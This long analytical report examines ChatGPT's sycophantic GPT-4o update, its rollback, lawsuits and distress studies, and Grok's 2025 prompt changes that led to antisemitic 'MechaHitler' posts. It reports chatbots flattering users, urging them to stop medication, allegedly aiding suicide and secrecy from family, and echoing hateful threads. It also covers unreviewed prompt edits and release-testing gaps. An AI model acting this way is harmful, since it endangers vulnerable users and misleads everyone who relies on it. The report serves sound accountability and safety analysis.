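Users complained immediately. When one asked about a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Willison (2025) quotes a Reddit user whose joke business plan was to sell "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called it "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the title of his post, advised him to invest $30,000. Other examples were alarming. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."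 Another person reported that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o insisted he was a messenger from God.

These examples don't measure how often the model behaved this way, because people chose them for being extreme and some users were trying to provoke it. But they show that the problem was easy to find, and a tester with a list of silly business ideas could have found it within hours.

By Saturday 26 April, Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.

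OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, and the teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room to find out what had happened. Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing during the Sydney episode, said that instructions alone could not easily undo the behaviour, because training had built it into the model. OpenAI reported that the new prompt had reduced much of the harm, but the company still replaced the model, which suggests that Parakhin was at least partly right.

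On Tuesday 29 April, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI restored the late-March version, known internally as GG, which also had a flattery problem.

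OpenAI also published its first explanation that week, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The detailed post-mortem followed on Friday 2 May. Users had identified the problem within hours, and OpenAI needed about two days to decide to remove the update and another two to remove it. This was quick compared with most recalls, but ChatGPT's audience was so large that many people could have asked it about their medication or marriage in that time.

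### What OpenAI promised

In the post-mortem, OpenAI made these commitments about future releases:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality would become launch-blocking concerns, even if the evidence was imperfect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
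- Vibe checks and other hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, so that they could give direct feedback before the release.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI had also promised in its first explanation to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities. In the post-mortem, it acknowledged that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said that such use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

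The launch-blocking promise is the most important because it addresses the decision that went wrong. In April, OpenAI gave the product team's numbers more weight than the testers' impression. But OpenAI did not say who would judge qualitative evidence or how serious it had to be. If two testers again thought a model seemed slightly off, managers could consider their concern, decide it was minor, and still claim to have followed the new procedure.

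Mowshowitz welcomed the change but wanted to give the testers a veto. If they agreed that something was wrong, the people who wanted to launch would have to persuade them otherwise. But testers' tastes vary, and a small group could block an improvement that most users would benefit from. He also proposed a more modest rule, under which the company could not launch until it had worked out why the testers were uneasy. This second rule would have been enough in April 2025, because the team already knew what it disliked about HH, and a day of asking the model about bad business ideas would have shown whether the team was right.

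He also noticed that the list did not include a promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. OpenAI promised to interpret feedback better and to test for sycophancy. Such tests could detect excessive flattery after training but would leave in place an incentive that produces it. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that experts saw no easy fix. One of them, the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, told Fortune that a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers train models. The volunteer alpha test has a similar limitation, since people who enjoy flattery in an A/B test may enjoy it there too.

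Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI kept its promises. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent verification. Its promise to communicate is easier to check. In June 2025, OpenAI's release notes listed known limitations of an update to voice mode and disclosed that the company was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, so OpenAI had quantitative evidence and did not have to rely on its testers' impressions.

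## ChatGPT after the rollback, 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI withdrew HH, the flattering update of April 2025, it returned ChatGPT to GG, the version of GPT-4o from late March. GG also flattered people. Altman acknowledged that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

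That was a reasonable choice for people who used ChatGPT for work. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so it could not tell from its release scores how much less GG flattered people than HH, or whether an older version would have been better. GPT-4o remained the default model until August 2025. For much of that time, OpenAI was also poorly placed to notice harm, because its investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

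### Cases and lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and it told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Georgetown Law describes a user who suspected he was living in a false reality. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication.

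These cases show an association between the conversations and the crises. The reporters were looking for such cases, so their total doesn't measure how common they are, and some of these people might have become ill without a chatbot. The transcripts are better evidence of what ChatGPT did than of what it caused, but telling a frightened man to stop his medication is a failure whether or not he does it.

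The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. According to their complaint, he was spending about four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes a reply in which the chatbot told him that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was "Still your friend." The parents allege that it also gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see what he intended and offered to help him write a note.

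OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Raine had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says that the complaint quotes selected passages that need more context, though it does not claim that the family invented the replies, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. The referrals do not contradict the family's account. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement.

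Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it later recalled, so HH played no part in his death. In his last days he was probably talking to GG, the version OpenAI later chose as the safe replacement for HH.

Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025. They included the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide that July. The family says his conversations with ChatGPT changed from recipes and coursework to intense emotional exchanges after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Some later suits have less to do with flattery and, if the allegations are true, involve a failure to stop misuse. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists one over a mass shooting at Florida State University and another by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against Gates's wife because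 they thought the evidence insufficient.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). They allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, contrasts the rule against reproducing copyrighted text in OpenAI's Model Spec, which users cannot override, with the guidance against regulated medical advice, which has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and did not set one where it would have protected their daughter. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and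 said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

That reply would not cover the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months from January. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February, so if the family's account is right, a newer model also steered him towards nihilism.

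On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) gives the main charge as promoting products as safe when they were harmful. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. The suits share the same counsel and contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

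Published accounts up to early December 2026 do not report a ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. Many of the private suits were part of a single coordinated proceeding in California, and OpenAI had not yet answered the Wan complaint when IBTimes UK described it. In December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

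### Why long conversations are harder to make safe

In the month the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that its training should have prevented after many messages over a long period.

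OpenAI did not explain the mechanism, but the admission fits Bing's behavior, since Bing's replies tended to follow the tone of the conversation so far. If an assistant has spent weeks telling a teenager that nobody else understands him, its next reply would tend to follow those earlier messages.

OpenAI also found that the classifiers that block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It separately described a user who has not slept for two nights and happily announces that he can now drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger and encourage him by asking curious questions. A filter that looks for self-harm language would not flag his message, because he has not mentioned self-harm.

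Microsoft had responded to Bing's problems in long conversations by limiting them to five turns. OpenAI instead added reminders to take a break and worked on making the model behave reliably for longer. A hard limit would have been a stronger safeguard, but it would also have interrupted people using ChatGPT for long programming sessions.

OpenAI separately reported testing a safeguard it calls safety summaries, as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies produced with and without the summaries.

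### The study with MIT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two studies of users' emotional attachment that OpenAI began with the MIT Media Lab in autumn 2024.

The first looked at ordinary use, mainly of voice mode. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs such as affection, pet names and requests for support, so no person had to read them. In November 2024 the researchers also offered users a short survey and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from especially heavy users of voice mode. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did.

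Emotional use was very uneven. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users hardly ever triggered most of the classifiers that detect signs of it. Those signs appeared regularly among the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss a change that affects only those few.

The second study was a 28-day randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups. Each group had a different combination of assistant version (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive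 use with harmful consequences.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month worse off on all four measures, after allowing for their scores at the start. The relationship was fairly weak. The correlation between time spent and the change in social contact was −0.217, so differences in use accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change.

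For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. These advantages faded with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. The Times summarized the result more simply, reporting that voice made no difference.

The trial cannot show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for this. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

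The trial had other limits on what it could detect. More than 60 per cent of the recruits did not complete it, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28 minutes, whereas the Raine complaint alleged four hours. The research also began before GG and HH existed, so it did not test the versions that OpenAI later recognised as too flattering.

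However, the trial is good evidence that design affects how long people use a chatbot, because it assigned the versions at random. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 and text for 4.4. Speaking may take longer than reading, which could explain part of the gap between voice and text.

### How many users showed signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, this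 comes to 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so these figures cannot be added together.

Such rare signs are hard to count accurately. In an invented example, 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and a classifier detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 999 wrongly. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could significantly change its estimates.

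The figures also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are ill or suicidal for other reasons. OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they cannot show whether the sycophantic versions made things worse. Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be underestimating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of the population is prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers everyone who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted only people who showed signs in a given week.

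### What the newer models' scores show

OpenAI reported large improvements from an update to GPT-5 in October 2025. The table shows its results on deliberately difficult conversations. Clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, and automated tests compared it with the 15 August version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | August GPT-5: acceptable replies | October GPT-5: acceptable replies |
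|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the low August scores do not describe ordinary use. This choice also exaggerates progress, because a new model is likely to do better on its predecessor's worst cases even if it has new weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance. The clinicians' comparison is a better check and shows a smaller improvement, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

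OpenAI has also claimed that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends, which cites an October 2026 report in the Wall Street Journal. This figure does not show how much sycophancy remains, because a fall from 30 to 10 per cent of replies and a fall from 3 to 1 per cent are both cuts of two-thirds.

The other claim is that newer models followed safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model. The improvement is substantial, but these rates are per response. At 99 per cent, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one that broke policy, if failures were independent. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would have any, but those that did would have more of them.

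Independent researchers have also found progress. According to Digital Trends, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both results support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but they do not confirm the two-thirds figure because they concern later models than GPT-5.

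Earlier outside tests had found remaining problems in GPT-5. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that took part, said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 had improved in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

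### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. The new model validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. Some users felt they had lost a friend and complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

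In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and said that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

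The memo is strong evidence that managers saw the safer model's manner as a commercial problem. Its target was also close to the measure that had favoured HH, since both depended on how many people came back each day. The memo does not show that OpenAI weakened a safeguard to reach the target. A company can also attract users with faster answers or better features, and test results suggest that safety improved in later models.

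On 14 October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions in most cases. He wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend if people wanted it to. The October update gave him some reason for confidence, but less than two weeks after his statement, OpenAI described its new measurements as initial and subject to change.

OpenAI argues for letting users choose because adults want different things from an assistant. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had preferred the model's warmth and needed more time to move creative work and other tasks to a newer model. It had since added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and overall style, and was developing a version for adults based on "treating adults like adults". It was also using software to predict which users were under 18.

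This has some merit. An assistant can be friendly without always agreeing with the user; it can still tell a novelist to keep his job, for example. In the MIT trial, people who began with high emotional dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought that some users would grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend, which is a reason not to remove a model abruptly.

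Letting people choose a version protects them less when the assistant affects their judgement. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a hidden truth to him is likely to choose the version that agrees with him. OpenAI partly addressed this by moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If Wan's parents are right, this did not stop GPT-4o from helping their daughter give up her medication, months after OpenAI had first withdrawn the model. It is unknown whether a newer model would have advised her differently.

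OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died. The company had announced the date two weeks earlier, saying that its newer models offered the improvements users had asked for and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated this at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and some admirers were already using it to build their own versions.

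## Grok's instruction changes in 2025

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. In July, it praised Hitler. xAI blamed both incidents on instructions sent to the model along with the user's message, and said the model itself had not changed. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from training, and OpenAI had to replace the model to get rid of it.

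xAI owns the social network X, formerly Twitter, where anyone can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply. People can also use Grok privately in a separate tab, and developers can reach the model through a programming interface. The public replies are easy to verify, and xAI has apologised for the worst of them. Its explanation of the cause is harder to check, because only the company has the logs.

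### The replies about South Africa

An xAI employee changed Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok then began inserting South African racial politics into replies about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Newsday (2025) reports that she concluded someone had "hard-coded" the answer, because chatbots' replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

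xAI largely confirmed this late on Thursday. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had circumvented the company's review process. It did not name the employee. Musk had been making similar claims about South Africa, and the hour of the change led many people to suspect him, according to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, but the hour proves nothing about who did it.

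The company made three promises, which IT-Online reproduces. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It would also have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock to catch what automated systems missed.

xAI should have fixed its review process sooner. In February, users had discovered an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk was not involved. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI removed it after users pointed it out. By May, then, the company had known for three months that one person could alter the persona of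 a public product without approval.

Grok's own account of the May incident was unreliable evidence. Its early replies to users included the claim that it had been instructed to discuss white genocide, but by the next morning its replies contradicted this. CNBC found that the earlier replies referred to X posts and news reports about the bot's odd behaviour, so the claim may have been a summary of what other people suspected.

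### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had complained for weeks that the bot was "parroting legacy media". Over the holiday weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt that it should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

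*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that by 8 July users were sharing a Grok reply that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". The New York Times tested Grok on political questions as xAI changed its instructions. According to The Decoder's summary, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, mainly on government and the economy, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

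Musk may have wanted a political shift of this kind, but the posts of 8 July were much worse. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently created to provoke people, had mocked children who died in floods in Texas. Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and it later described camps as an effective solution. It also called itself "MechaHitler" and, Jewish Insider reports, offered detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's home and sexually assaulting him.

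xAI did not claim that Grok's posts were fakes, and some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Still, some users were leading the bot on, and screenshots can leave out part of an exchange. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, warned in *No, Grok, No* that a message to Grok could even contain invisible instructions.

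xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and gave a timeline. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had changed the code "upstream" of the bot, meaning the software that prepares a request before it reaches the model. The update caused that software to add a set of outdated instructions. At about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, roughly 16 hours later, xAI switched off @grok.

### How matching a thread's tone goes wrong

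To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see whether the fault disappears. They blamed three of the added instructions. The first was to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

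None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but they could still produce a hateful reply. In a hypothetical case, a man posts that his train is late and blames foreign drivers. Two people add cruder remarks about foreigners, and a fourth person tags @grok and asks what it thinks. All these messages are part of the text the model has to continue. With ordinary instructions, the model might look up the cause of the delay and report a signal failure.

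The added lines make that answer less likely. A sober report on signals does not match the tone of the thread. The bot is told not to repeat what people have already written, so it has to add something new rather than summarise the complaint. It is also told to be engaging and is allowed to offend. A new insult about foreigners satisfies all of these instructions. If another user then tags the bot, it has to match the tone of a thread that now includes its own insult.

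This agrees with xAI's finding that the instructions made Grok "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech in the same thread. It also explains how Grok could behave normally elsewhere on X during the same 16 hours. A tester who started a new, polite conversation would have seen nothing wrong.

A chatbot can match a user's tone without distorting the content. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's conversations on X, includes an exchange in which a user swore at the bot and asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok swore back, but explained that heat was changing the proteins in the muscle. Tone is harder to separate from content in an antisemitic thread, where a sneering remark about someone's surname also expresses the conspiracy theory.

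### Tests of the model and a fault upstream

The web page *groks instructies* preserves a longer version of xAI's July statement that describes its tests. A third party made the copy, but its passages on the cause match those Engadget quotes. According to this text, xAI first tests each new version of the underlying model for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the X bot and runs end-to-end tests and red-teaming, including tests of the bot's system prompt against the range of personas found on X.

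This design is sensible because the second stage covers the whole product and, at least as described, includes the kind of user who would bring out the fault. But xAI says it runs both stages before connecting a new model to the bot, and the 7 July update changed only the code around an existing model. If only a new model triggered the full tests, the update could have gone live without them.

xAI also wrote, more generally, that it evaluates changes to @grok before releasing them. In August 2025 Lily Lim, its head of legal affairs, made the same claim in a letter to members of Congress. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said that the company conducted "extensive evaluations" before any update. Her claim is difficult to reconcile with the company's account of the cause. Either xAI evaluated the July update and the tests missed the problem, or it released the update without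 the evaluation she described.

The tests could also have missed the fault if they bypassed the faulty code. Suppose an engineer takes the approved prompt from a file, adds some sample posts and sends both straight to the model. The replies may be fine, but the test leaves out the eleven extra instructions that the updated software attaches to the live bot's prompt. After the incident, xAI said it had rerun end-to-end tests with simulations of the threads that had produced the offending replies, and had added new pre-release processes. It did not publish the test results.

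### Whether the May promises should have caught it

The July change altered the bot's instructions without requiring an edit to the prompt file. If xAI kept its May promise by requiring approval for every edit to that file, the July change might never have triggered the new check. A second engineer could also have reviewed the code and noticed nothing alarming, because the update reactivated instructions that were already in the system.

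This may excuse the engineer, but not the company. The employee who acted alone in May had shown that a few sentences could change what Grok told the public, so xAI needed to control all the text that reached the model by any route. A simple program could have compared the final instructions with the approved version, detected the eleven extra lines without judging their politics or tone, and stopped the bot.

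Publishing the prompt did not help either, because the version on GitHub on 8 July contained only part of the instructions Grok was receiving. The promised monitoring worked slightly better. xAI noticed the posts that morning but left the bot running until 3:13 p.m., more than three hours later. Its statement did not explain the delay. In the days after Musk's announcement, Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). A bot that posts in public at that speed needs someone on duty with the authority to switch it off before investigating.

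The senators and representatives who signed that letter, dated 21 July, asked what checks xAI had introduced after May and whether its tests had shown any warning signs before release. Lim's letter was a reply to a different group of lawmakers. In the answers Jewish Insider quotes, she addresses the cause and the repairs, but not why the checks promised in May had failed.

### Whether the published instructions were enough

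Many people at first blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI deleted on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). According to an analysis carried by CBS News, that line and the one about media bias were likely key factors. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how such systems respond.

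Mowshowitz did not believe that the published line alone could have caused Grok's behavior. He was confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He also quoted X user Wyatt Walls, who had noticed a larger change two days earlier, when xAI removed warnings to treat X posts and search results with caution. Without those warnings, Grok would be more likely to treat a conspiracy theory in a thread as reliable information.

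The sequence of events suggests that permission to make politically incorrect claims did not cause Grok's "MechaHitler" posts by itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that after the apology, xAI's instructions again allowed such claims but now required empirical evidence. If the permission alone had caused the posts, they should have started again. Instead, Grok's replies to users who wanted "MechaHitler" back described it as a bug. The comparison is imperfect because xAI had also launched a new model by then and said it was blocking hate speech before it reached X.

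The added instructions are therefore a better explanation of the trigger. They took effect hours before the worst posts, xAI's ablations pointed to them, and the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally. But they may not explain why the posts were so extreme, since the same three lines might have made a more carefully trained assistant rude without leading it to recommend Hitler.

Musk's remarks suggest that training mattered too. On 9 July he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and the next day he referred to a fault in the system prompt. According to *Bacon joins probe into Musk and Grok AI over allegations of antisemitism* (Wendling, 2025), he wrote on 12 July that his team had spent hours trying to solve "this" through the prompt, but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". By "this" he may have meant Grok's politics in general.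 If he meant the posts of 8 July, he contradicted xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model.

Lim told Congress that no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning had played a part in the incident. That would rule out a sudden change in the model, but not a weakness it already had. It also doesn't explain what Musk's "improvement" of 4 July was. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office, shows that lawmakers had asked about this directly. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected at the time that the update was an early release of Grok 4, but nobody has published evidence that the July bot was running that model. She said that fixing the problem would probably require retraining and that changes to the prompt could only be "Band-Aids", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's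 xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

### Grok 4 and its search for an identity

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it had shut down the X bot. The company had planned the launch before the incident and did not postpone it. Users soon found two new faults, both of which involved the model's habit of searching the web and X before answering.

When Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it did something similar for questions about abortion and immigration, but not when asked which mango is best. The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. Willison's explanation was that Grok inferred whose opinion it should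 hold from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. Grok's response to a different wording of the question supports this explanation. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, it gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

xAI confirmed this explanation on 15 July. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order to "align itself with the company". A reader who checked the published prompt for bias would have found no instruction to do this. The model had filled a gap in its persona by searching.

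Grok 4's other fault was that it consistently replied "Hitler" when people asked for its surname, according to *Grok Raises Questions, Meta Poaches Talent, California Reframes AI Regulations*. xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

Web search can expose a model to reports of its persona's past failures, as probably happened with Bing Chat. Posts and news stories about a scandal become some of the most prominent pages about the bot, and the model may treat a report of what an earlier version did as a fact about itself. If it repeats the failure, people write about that too, which adds to the pages that later searches can find.

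Ordinary testing before release can easily miss identity failures that depend on search results. If xAI had asked Grok 4 for its surname on 7 July, the search would not have found the "MechaHitler" posts, because Grok had not yet written them. The same model with the same prompt could pass a test and then fail it two days later. A company can deal with this by repeating questions about identity after every scandal, or by planting false stories about the bot in test search results to see whether it treats them as true.

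xAI told Grok 4 to base its answers on independent analysis and not on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". For questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, it was to distrust outside sources and avoid searching. This should stop the surname reply, but it has a cost. A user who asks what Grok posted on 8 July is also asking about its behaviour, and the most reliable answers are in the outside reports that the model is supposed to avoid. The instruction also relies on the model's own "knowledge and values", so it works only if training has given the model a stable persona to rely on. xAI seems to have recognised that an instruction was not enough, because it said a fix to the underlying model was in progress.

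### What outsiders could check

xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had also released models before their reports were ready, but that most leading companies had published some safety information about their most powerful models. A researcher quoted by TechCrunch said that other developers at least did something to assess safety before release and document the findings, but that xAI did not.

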